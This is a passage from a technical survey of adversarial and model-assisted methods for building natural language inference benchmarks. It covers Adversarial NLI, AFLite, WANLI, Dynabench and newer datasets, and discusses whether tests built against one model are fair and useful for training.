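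| Type of inference | Original paper, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | *ANLIzing*, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and ages | 38% / 32% / 17% | 41% / 39% / 20% |
| Outside facts and plausibility ("Reasoning") | 53% / 59% / 58% | 58% / 63% / 64% |
| Names and what pronouns refer to ("Reference") | 13% / 20% / 12% | 25% / 29% / 28% |
| Negation, comparison, cause and effect ("Basic") | 18% / 21% / 30% | 31% / 41% / 50% |
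| Word meaning ("Lexical") | 13% / 21% / 33% | counted under "Basic" |
| Wordplay, syntax and implied meaning ("Tricky") | 22% / 20% / 26% | 30% / 29% / 26% |

Outside knowledge is the most common requirement in every round. For example, one news premise reports that a biker collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis says that the lamppost was stationary. Both checkers chose entailment, but the model chose neutral. In a "Tricky" example, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis says he gave "some" of it. The label is contradiction, because "some" suggests "not all". The model answered entailment, and logically "all" does entail "some".

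Nie and colleagues suggest that the rise in basic, lexical and tricky inferences in round 3 fits the idea that stronger models push writers towards harder examples. They add that the change of sources, the different target models or the writers could also explain it. In the fuller coding, "Basic" examples rose from 31% to 41% between rounds 1 and 2, but the premises came from Wikipedia in both, so new sources can't explain that rise. They could explain much of the change in round 3, since 55% of the examples based on news are "Basic", compared with 37% of those based on Wikipedia.

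Williams, Thrush and Kiela also measured the probability that each of eight models gave to the correct label. The largest ALBERT model did best. Across the whole development set, it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical examples and between 0.56 and 0.63 on the other four main types, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Among the numerical examples, those involving dates were easier (0.67) than those that required counting things mentioned in the text (0.59).

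The published version ranks "Tricky" as the hardest type for every model, followed by "Reasoning" and "Reference". The 2020 version, which tested mostly smaller models, put "Reference" first. Neither ranking is reliable. In the published main table, "Tricky" has the lowest figure for only three of the eight models. The column headings are also in doubt, because the main table's figures for "Basic" appear under "Reasoning" in the appendix, and its figures for "Reference" appear under "Basic". The figures for "Numerical" are the same in both places, and it was the easiest type for each of the five newest models.

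A second linguist recoded 300 of the examples, and the two linguists agreed on 72% of decisions about the main types on average. Williams, Thrush and Kiela compare this with 50% for chance, but chance agreement depends on how often each person uses a tag. One linguist tagged 176 examples as "Reasoning" and the other tagged 226, so they would agree on about 54% by chance. They agreed on 59%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.1. Kappa is about 0.2 for "Tricky" and about 0.75 for numerical examples. The decline in numerical examples over the rounds is therefore a solid finding, but which kind of inference models find hardest depends a good deal on who sorts the examples.

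## Filtering out easy examples and writing new ones with a model's help

Adversarial data collection is expensive. Kiela and colleagues estimated that an example with a checked label cost about 50 cents for SNLI, 64 cents for MultiNLI and a dollar for Adversarial NLI, and they expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool. Other researchers have kept benchmarks hard by deleting the easy examples from an existing dataset, or by having a language model write new examples for people to check. But Kiela and colleagues moved the adversarial method to a public website, where volunteers could take part.

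### Deleting what a simple classifier can predict

Gururangan and colleagues had sorted SNLI's test pairs into easy and hard ones with a classifier that was given only the hypothesis. AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) uses the whole pair, so it can also remove clues that nobody has identified. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a dataset of commonsense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI and MultiNLI. AFLite uses a large model only once and small classifiers for the repeated rounds, whereas an earlier filter of this kind retrained a large model in every round.

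On SNLI, it works as follows.

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training pairs, then set those pairs aside.
2. Run the other pairs through this RoBERTa and save the list of numbers that it computes for each pair just before choosing a label. These lists stay fixed from now on.
3. Train a linear classifier, which only weights the numbers and adds them up, on 50,000 random pairs. Have it label all the others. Do this 64 times with different random pairs.
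4. Score each pair by how often it got the right label from classifiers that had not trained on it.
5. Delete the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining pairs. Stop when fewer than 10,000 pairs reach 0.75.

Le Bras and colleagues call the score in step 4 the predictability score. For a pair *i* it is

p(*i*) = (correct predictions for *i* by classifiers that did not train on it) / (all predictions for *i* by such classifiers)

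One pair that AFLite deleted has the premise "A woman, in a green shirt, preparing to run on a treadmill" and the hypothesis "A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill", with the label contradiction. The first round starts with about 495,000 pairs, and each classifier trains on a tenth of them, so about 58 of the 64 classifiers do not train on this pair. If 55 of those 58 predict "contradiction", the pair scores 55/58, or 0.95, and becomes a candidate for deletion. If only 30 do, it scores 0.52 and stays. As AFLite deletes pairs with "sleep", later classifiers have fewer examples linking the word to contradiction, so a pair that once scored 0.8 may fall below the threshold.

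The average of all the scores is the expected accuracy of these classifiers on new pairs. Ideally, a builder would find the subset of the data with the lowest average, but there are far too many subsets to try. Deleting the highest-scoring pairs in batches is a practical approximation.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with two classes arranged in circles, which a linear classifier can't separate. Three-quarters of the points also carried a planted clue that gave away the class. On the easiest version, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, so the filter had removed the clue and left a task that a suitable model could still do.

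### What was left of SNLI

AFLite can use numerical representations of the examples from any model, and Le Bras and colleagues tried three models. The last three columns show results for models trained and tested on filtered pairs.

| | All of SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
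| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

Filtering with RoBERTa lowered its accuracy by 30 points and people's by 10. The smaller training set explains only about four of the 30 points, judging by the random subset. Repeating the filtering matters more, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% when the researchers used a single model and deleted the same number of pairs all at once.

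Le Bras and colleagues took the human scores from the five labels that SNLI's workers had given each validated pair in 2015, without testing anyone again. RoBERTa scores 4.5 points above people on the full data and 15 points below them on the filtered data, but that second gap shrinks to about nine points when the filter uses BERT's representations and three when it uses ESIM's. AFLite deletes pairs that simple classifiers can label from a model's representations, so scores were bound to fall, and RoBERTa's 30-point drop doesn't measure how much it had relied on shortcuts.

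Some deleted pairs contain no obvious shortcut to the label. One has a caption about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis "A man smiles", which is an easy but real inference. Some surviving pairs are hard because their labels are doubtful. "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" is paired with "A man giving a speech" and labelled neutral, where many readers would choose entailment. Classifiers seldom predict the label given to a mislabelled pair, so the filter tends to keep such pairs. That probably contributes to the drop in the human score. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may also remove pairs that are simply easy.

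On MultiNLI, filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.2%. The paper's results table lists those figures under a question-answering dataset, but its text gives 66.2% as the MultiNLI score, and RoBERTa usually scores about 90% on that dataset.

The filtered pairs were also more useful for training. To measure this, Le Bras and colleagues stopped the filter earlier, at 182,000 pairs, and tested RoBERTa on the HANS pairs where each heuristic gives the wrong answer. The figures are averages of five runs.

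| Heuristic | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the third of the data that the filter selected scored higher than models trained on all of it. However, results varied widely between runs, and the constituent score after filtered training had a standard deviation of 15 points. On the stress tests from Naik and colleagues, the two kinds of model differed by less than two points. On Adversarial NLI, after further training on each round's own examples, the models first trained on filtered data led by 6.6 points on round 1, 0.8 on round 2 and 2.7 on round 3.

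### WANLI

A filter can't add kinds of inference that a dataset lacks. To build *WANLI* (Worker-and-AI NLI), Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, write new pairs that imitate the most useful ones in MultiNLI. They call the method collaborative rather than adversarial because nobody is trying to fool a model.

1. **Find good examples to imitate.** The team fine-tuned RoBERTa on MultiNLI in five passes over the data and recorded its answers after each one. A pair is *ambiguous* if the model's confidence in the right label varied a lot from pass to pass. The most ambiguous quarter became 98,176 seeds. The team grouped each seed with the four pairs of the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly, which often require the same kind of reasoning.
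2. **Write new pairs.** GPT-3 saw the five pairs and an instruction to write another with the same relationship, and it did this five times for each group. This produced 372,404 usable pairs for $678.
3. **Filter them.** The team removed faulty pairs, including 79,278 in which the premise and hypothesis were the same, and kept the more ambiguous half of the rest.
4. **Have people label them.** Two workers looked at each of 118,724 pairs and could edit it, discard it or label it as it stood. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, 5,000 of them for testing.

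One group of seed examples was about percentages that add up to 100, such as a 5 percent chance that a part has no defects and a 95 percent chance that it has at least one. GPT-3 wrote "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied", and the workers labelled the pair entailment. To write this pair, GPT-3 only had to copy the pattern in the seeds, without solving the task.

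Step 3 needed a measure of ambiguity for pairs that had no label yet and that RoBERTa had not trained on. Liu and colleagues used

σ(*x*) = max over labels *y* of SD[ p₁(*y* | *x*), …, p₅(*y* | *x*) ]

where pₑ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that RoBERTa gave label *y* after pass *e*, and SD is the standard deviation. If the probabilities for entailment are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, their standard deviation is 0.28, so the pair has a score of at least 0.28. If RoBERTa gives every label the same probability after each pass, the score is 0. On MultiNLI pairs that the team had kept out of training, this estimate had a correlation of 0.53 with the ordinary measure of ambiguity, so it is a fairly rough guide.

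In pilot studies, the workers' edits often brought back clues already familiar from NLI data. The team therefore used an edit only if both workers had edited the pair, which happened for 3.5% of the final dataset. If the two workers chose different labels, the team picked one at random. The labels were also uneven, with only 15% contradictions, although the seeds were balanced. GPT-3 had difficulty imitating contradictions, probably because most of its training text was coherent.

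A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI, so WANLI's hypotheses still contain clues to the label, but weaker ones. The locations mentioned in WANLI are also less varied, with the United States accounting for 46% of them, up from 26% in MultiNLI.

The table shows how RoBERTa did after training on different data.

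| Training data | Pairs | HANS | Adversarial NLI | GLUE diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI, random part | 103,000 | 71.2% | 29.0% | 64.7% |
| MultiNLI, filtered by AFLite | 103,000 | 73.7% | 33.1% | 60.5% |
| MultiNLI, most ambiguous pairs | 103,000 | 74.9% | 32.7% | 65.0% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 36.8% | 71.6% |

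Training on WANLI instead of MultiNLI raised accuracy by 11 points on HANS and nine on Adversarial NLI, with about a quarter as many pairs. Training on only MultiNLI's most ambiguous pairs gave little of that benefit, so most of it must come from the new pairs or their labels. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test each step separately. Models trained on AFLite's filtered version of MultiNLI did worse on HANS than models trained on the full dataset, so AFLite's success on SNLI looks less general.

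McCoy, Min and Linzen found that HANS scores can vary a lot between runs, and Liu and colleagues report no averages over several runs. They do give a second set of results for RoBERTa trained on WANLI. These results match the first set on Adversarial NLI and almost match it on HANS, but are ten points lower on a set of tests from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The gains also appeared with Google's T5, which was not used to build the dataset. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 86% on HANS and from 31% to 38% on Adversarial NLI.

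WANLI is not a full substitute for the other datasets, though. RoBERTa trained on WANLI alone scored 80.2% on MultiNLI's matched development pairs, ten points below the version trained on MultiNLI. It scored 41.1% on Adversarial NLI, only eight points better than guessing, while RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI scored 55.2%.

### Dynabench

In September 2020, Meta AI, then called Facebook AI, launched Dynabench, a website that collected examples for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. The procedure was much like Adversarial NLI's, but writers could also see which words had most affected the model's answer.

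Kiela and colleagues counted 170,294 NLI examples over four rounds. The three published rounds of Adversarial NLI contain 169,265, so if the two totals cover the same kinds of example, the fourth round had only about 1,000 when they wrote. They also give a verified error rate of 33% for the four rounds, which must be measured differently from the 18%, 8% and 9% that Nie and colleagues reported for the first three. On the earlier measure, the combined rate would be about 11% at most, even if every new example had fooled the models. The fourth round does not seem to have been released.

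Kiela and colleagues saw a risk that writers would concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses while newer models lost abilities gained from earlier rounds. They recommended testing on every round and on good fixed test sets, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. They also hoped that a longer-lasting benchmark would justify the higher cost per example.

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, later took over Dynabench, which by then had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples across all its tasks. The platform also began hosting competitions. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), about a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, describes Dynabench leaderboards that would stay open indefinitely. In mid-2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still presented Dynabench as the platform behind its working group. It is unclear whether the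 site still accepts new NLI examples in late 2026.

### Who writes, what counts as hard, and what people check

| Method | Who writes | What makes an example hard | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Paid crowd workers | The target model gets it wrong | The examples that fooled the model |
| AFLite | Nobody new | Linear classifiers often get it wrong | Nothing new |
| WANLI | GPT-3, with a few human edits | RoBERTa's answers varied during training | Every example, by two workers |
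| Dynabench | Volunteers and paid workers | The target model gets it wrong | At least the examples that fooled the model |

If an example counts as hard when a model gets it wrong, mislabeled examples look hard too. Adversarial NLI had people check the apparent model errors, and in the later rounds they confirmed only about half. AFLite has no such check, so it inherits any mistakes in the original labels. In WANLI, workers chose the labels themselves, so it didn't matter if GPT-3 failed to write the contradiction it was supposed to. Checking was also fairly cheap, at 12 cents per worker for each example. Including the payment for GPT-3, a finished pair cost about 27 cents before fees.

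### Datasets of 2025 and 2026

Newer projects give more of the work to language models, and they differ mainly in how much checking people do. *VAULT* (2025) describes a system in which Meta's language model Llama 4 Scout writes adversarial hypotheses and three models check each pair. The pairs then go into the training data of a small RoBERTa. With one of its methods for retrieving source material, requiring all three models to approve a pair changed accuracy on Adversarial NLI by less than a point in either direction. The scores were around 80%, far above the 54% Nie and colleagues reported for a larger RoBERTa, so the two tests are probably not comparable.

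Using models as checkers can also make a benchmark easier. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on pairs of sentences where only one is grammatical. Among the pairs that people had judged valid, those that the model-based check flagged for removal were 18.9 points harder for open language models than the rest. Removing the flagged pairs raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random. The study didn't cover NLI, but a similar check there could discard good examples because they are hard for the checking model.

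*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) combined model-written text, filtering and human checks to test knowledge of eight Southeast Asian countries. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The label is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. GPT-5.2 wrote the premises from Wikipedia topics and then three hypotheses for each, under rules meant to prevent the clues found in SNLI and MultiNLI. The hypotheses for one premise could differ by at most four words in length, a contradiction couldn't simply add "not", and an entailment couldn't repeat much of the premise.

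The team then tested the English versions with DeBERTa-v3, a strong NLI model, and a classifier that used only word counts. A pair passed only if both got it wrong, and GPT-5.2 rewrote the others. Although the pairs had been written under strict rules about wording, only 492 of 23,712 (2.07%) passed at the first attempt, and each of the three later rounds added about 1%.

Native speakers checked the labels of the final pairs and changed 8.9% of them. This step was essential because a filter that keeps only the pairs two classifiers get wrong will keep many that GPT-5.2 mislabelled. The finished dataset has 1,443 "normal" pairs and 717 "hard" ones that came from rewriting. Each normal premise has all three of its hypotheses, so one pair that passed the filter probably brought in others that hadn't. This may partly explain why the 17 models tested scored on average 11.6% lower on the hard set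 in the regional languages and 13.2% lower in English.

Other builders check only a sample of the model-written examples. FoNLI, from *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026), tests Japanese particles with meanings such as "only" and "even". A language model wrote variants of 1,041 base examples, and three native speakers labelled two variants of each. If the majority label for both matched the base example's label, the researchers kept all of its variants, and otherwise they dropped the whole group. The final dataset has 5,737 examples, but people labelled at most 2,082 of the model-written variants, so many of the labels depend on the assumption that the unchecked variants also keep the base example's label.

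## Whether a test built against one model is fair to others

Adversarial NLI's test sets contain only verified errors, so for a target model *f*, the test is a sample of *f*'s own mistakes. The expected accuracy of any model *g* on it is

P(*g* right | *f* wrong) = 1 − P(*f* and *g* both wrong) / P(*f* wrong)

If *g* is *f* itself, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0, however well *f* does on ordinary text. Any other model's score depends on how many of *f*'s mistakes it also makes.

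Suppose models A and B each label 900 of 1,000 ordinary examples correctly, and a test consists of the 100 that A got wrong. A scores 0%. B scores about 90% if its errors are independent of A's, but 50% if it shares half of A's errors. A test built from B's errors would swap the two models' scores. Suppose a weaker model, C, labels only 800 of the 1,000 correctly, but its errors are independent of A's. C scores about 80% on A's errors, 30 points higher than B does if B shares half of them, although C makes twice as many errors as B on the ordinary examples.

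Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, concludes that absolute scores on tests built against a model are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". For any model that makes mistakes, somebody could build a test on which it scores zero, and similar models would do badly too. Somebody could also build such a test against a careful person, who will sometimes disagree with the majority label. Bowman found several papers that cited Adversarial NLI results without mentioning how the examples had been selected, including one that used them to claim that language models ignore negation. He treats whether these tests can still rank models as a separate question, and the case of B and C shows that they sometimes can't.

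### Target models and their rivals in Adversarial NLI

The table shows the three target models, each with a rival that had similar training data.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 target) | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa (round 2 target) | + FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
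| BERT | + round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| RoBERTa (round 3 target) | + FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| BERT | + rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |

On round 1, RoBERTa beats BERT by 48 points, compared with four on MultiNLI. On round 3, BERT beats RoBERTa by 13 points, although it is almost five points behind on MultiNLI. Guessing would also score BERT's 33.4%, so its lead isn't evidence of a skill that RoBERTa lacks. RoBERTa scores below chance because it was the target. It scores above zero because workers faced several copies of it that don't all make the same mistakes.

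Nie and colleagues conclude that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a 2019 model with a different design) have different weaknesses, possibly because they learned from different text. The differences shrank after each model had trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three adversarial rounds.

| Model trained on all the data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
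| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

RoBERTa leads XLNet by six points on the round built against BERT, but trails it by two and four points on the two rounds built against RoBERTa. Each round has 1,000 to 1,200 test examples, so the two-point gap could be chance. Kiela and colleagues judge from results like these that how much a test depends on the model it was built against is not yet a big problem.

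### Eighteen models as the adversary

Adversarial NLI used only two kinds of target model, and the premises and workers may also have differed between rounds. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead used filtering, which takes little effort to repeat with any model as the adversary. They adapted AFLite, which deletes examples that simple classifiers can label from a model's internal representations. They trained the classifiers on training pairs and used them to remove easy examples from the development set. They ran this filter with 18 models on SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of commonsense questions, then scored all 18 on every filtered set.

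Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all the models. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI's full development set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the large version of DeBERTa-v3. The models' ranking also changed from one filter to the next. Some of that change is noise, because when nearly all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few examples can move a model several places.

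When the filter and the model under test came from the same pretrained model, nearly every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise doesn't explain this, because random changes would have moved some models up.

The filters also tended to keep pairs on which SNLI's and MultiNLI's annotators had agreed less, especially when the adversary was strong. Agreement was consistently high on the pairs removed in the first pass. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

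The team then tested the models on Adversarial NLI after training them on SNLI and MultiNLI. About half scored at chance on round 1, while the stronger ones scored well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better than chance, and RoBERTa was well below it. With just two target models, Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about adversarial collection. They advise researchers to test many models and not to use the adversary's own score to measure how hard a dataset is. Combining several adversaries might spread the disadvantage, but it wouldn't remove the bias toward disputed examples, because every adversary they tried tended to select them.

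Benchmark builders still select examples this way. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks drop questions that a set number of models in a panel answer correctly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tests this method on seven language models and 2,665 questions about Taiwan. For each model, the builders dropped the questions that the other six had all answered correctly and scored the model on the rest. The models ranked in the same order as on the full set.

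The result is encouraging, but the filter is mild. Dropping a question that six models all got right takes one correct answer from each, so their order relative to one another can't change, and only the seventh model can move in the ranking. Adversarial NLI's filter is much harsher because it keeps only the examples that one model gets wrong.

### What a good benchmark needs

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that models had outgrown the standard tests, but argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test.

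One problem with a test built against a single model is the incentive it creates. A new model can top the leaderboard without making fewer mistakes than the target, by making different ones, because the test contains no examples that would expose them. A research team could even do this on purpose by avoiding the text the target was pretrained on.

A test built against one model can also lose coverage, because it mostly measures the parts of the task that model got wrong. If the target model handles passive sentences well, few of them will enter the test, and a later model that gets every passive wrong will lose few points.

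Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark and believe no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task meets all four.

- **Validity.** A clearly higher score should mean that a system is better at the task. The examples must cover the full range of language in the chosen domain, and contain too few clues for a system to approach human scores without the right skills.
- **Reliable labels.** Builders should remove careless mistakes and have a way to handle examples on which careful people disagree.
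- **Statistical power.** The test must be large enough, or hard enough, to detect differences that matter.
- **No reward for bias.** The benchmark should favor a system without harmful social biases over an equally good one that has them. Bowman and Dahl suggest publishing separate bias tests alongside the main score.

The third criterion explains much of the appeal of adversarial tests. A few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many examples. The standard formula for comparing two independent samples gives about 12 times as many, which would still be expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars. Adversarial collection avoids that expense by making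 the test harder, but it also makes the test less valid.

They would rather fix ordinary collection, for example by having linguists work with the crowd workers and paying bonuses for avoiding overused words. They also see a place for occasional adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems.

Kiela and colleagues defend moving targets by arguing that a system's worst case matters more than its average if people will rely on it in critical settings. They propose measuring how often people can fool a model that answers them live. This avoids the selection effect because each model faces its own adversaries. In the invented case, writers who tried the same 1,000 examples on each model would fool A and B equally often, and C twice as often. Their measure is close to Bowman and Dahl's competition, so the two sides disagree mostly about fixed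 test sets made of one model's errors, such as Adversarial NLI's three published rounds.

Kiela and colleagues also accept that writing to fool a model can produce unnatural examples, and they suggest mixing in ordinary, preferably naturally occurring, text. They acknowledge that they can't account for future models, but assume that a group of good current models is a reasonable stand-in. On comparing results over time, they point out that machine translation competitions change their test sets every year and researchers manage without comparing scores across years.

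They also cite GPT-3's score on Adversarial NLI, barely above chance, as evidence that models were still far from human performance. Although GPT-3 was not one of the target models, Bowman warns against drawing this kind of conclusion from an absolute score.

### Whether adversarial examples are better for training

Adversarial NLI's training data could be useful even if its test is unfair to other models. Nie and colleagues replaced about 163,000 of the 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI training pairs with the same number of Adversarial NLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on the Adversarial NLI development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on round 1 and from 31.1% to 40.5% on round 3. Its accuracy changed by 0.1 points on SNLI and stayed at 90.8% on MultiNLI's matched pairs. The new examples therefore helped on tests collected in the same way but made almost no difference on SNLI or MultiNLI's matched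 pairs. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of having a model in the loop, because the premises, workers and pay also differed between the datasets.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, isolated the effect of writing against a model with a randomized experiment. They showed 10,000 short Wikipedia passages to crowd workers, who wrote five questions for each passage and marked the answers in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write with no model present. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and the first two groups got another 15 cents for each question the model answered wrongly. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

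The researchers then built training sets of equal size with the same number of questions from each passage. For the BERT group, one set had only questions that had fooled the model, and another had questions drawn at random from all the group's questions. A third set had questions from workers who had no model. The table shows how often RoBERTa's answer exactly matched the marked answer after training on each set of about 11,300 questions.

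| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the BERT group | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Models trained on adversarial questions did better on other adversarial questions than models trained on ordinary ones. This included DROP, whose builders had also used a model in the loop. They did worse on most other tests. When the researchers trained BERT instead, the version trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six.

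In the development sets for the BERT group, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers asked for them less often. Bowman and Dahl had described this kind of loss of coverage, and it seems to have hurt the models trained on the data.

Training on the random questions usually worked better than training on only the successful ones. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model changes what people write, and that this matters more than whether they succeed. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, had found verified errors much more valuable for training than unverified examples, especially in later rounds. One difference is that Adversarial NLI's checkers looked at every apparent error, while Kaushik's team checked only about a fifth of the questions. Faulty questions are more likely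 than good ones to "fool" a model, so the team's set of successful questions may have contained more mistakes.

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round of question answering. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied many rounds of NLI. To make that affordable, they used only two labels, entailed or not entailed, and ten premises, which were paragraphs from old books on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. In each of 20 rounds, workers wrote 550 hypotheses under each of three conditions. In the first, they worked without a model. In the second, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed. In the third, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the examples written so far under that condition. At least three other people labelled each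 hypothesis, and the researchers dropped any hypothesis without strong agreement.

The important difference from Adversarial NLI was the test set. Three of the researchers and five invited specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same ten premises without a model in the loop, and the team removed 21 whose labels other people found unclear. The selection of test examples therefore didn't favor any of the three conditions.

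Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. By round 20, the model trained against the updated adversary reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which therefore scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues calculate that a small number of them was still better value than a larger number of ordinary ones.

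| | No model | Unchanging model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| ALBERT's test accuracy after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The second and third rows, which are based on equal numbers of examples, show that the adversarial hypotheses were more varied and revealed the label less often. The last row shows that the adversarial data also helped ALBERT, which hadn't been the adversary. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the updated model's data than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so some of the benefit was specific to the model that the workers had been trying to fool.

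The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data worked better at first, which matches the question-answering study's result after its single round. The later gains from adversarial data appeared on new hypotheses about the same ten premises. On HANS and MultiNLI's mismatched pairs, all three final models did about as well as the model they had started from. Neither study found that adversarial data helps much on ordinary text from other sources.

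The experiment also collected far more hypotheses per premise than Adversarial NLI, which has at most 18. By the end of round 4, when ordinary data was still ahead, each of the experiment's ten premises had about 140 checked hypotheses in each condition. Adversarial NLI's thousands of premises may compensate for this, since what a model learns from one premise can help with another, but an experiment on ten premises can't settle whether three rounds were enough.

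### When more rounds stop helping

Kiela and colleagues expected that writers would eventually expose any bias if the rounds continued. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) tested that idea mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. In their simplest model, each round trains a classifier that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of its current data. Writers then find a perfect sample of its errors, and the next round's data is a mixture of the original data and all the errors found so far. The final classifier is the majority vote of the classifiers from all the rounds.

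Three rounds are enough to reduce the error from ε to the order of ε². Suppose the three classifiers are *h*₀, *h*₁ and *h*₂, the mixtures have equal parts, and the original data is representative of the whole task.

- *h*₀ is wrong on at most ε of all examples.
- Half of *h*₁'s training data consists of *h*₀'s errors. If *h*₁ is wrong on at most ε of the mixture, it is wrong on at most 2ε of either half. So *h*₀ and *h*₁ are both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all examples.
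- The data for *h*₂ has three equal parts, so it is wrong on at most 3ε of each part. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with *h*₀ and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with *h*₁.

The majority vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of all examples. If ε is 5%, the vote is wrong on at most 2.75% of examples, and if ε is 1%, at most 0.11%.

After that, further progress of the same kind is not guaranteed. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the majority vote's error can stay at or above ε²/8 however many rounds there are. Each new set of errors takes up part of a mixture on which the classifier is allowed some mistakes, so later classifiers can misclassify examples that earlier ones got right.

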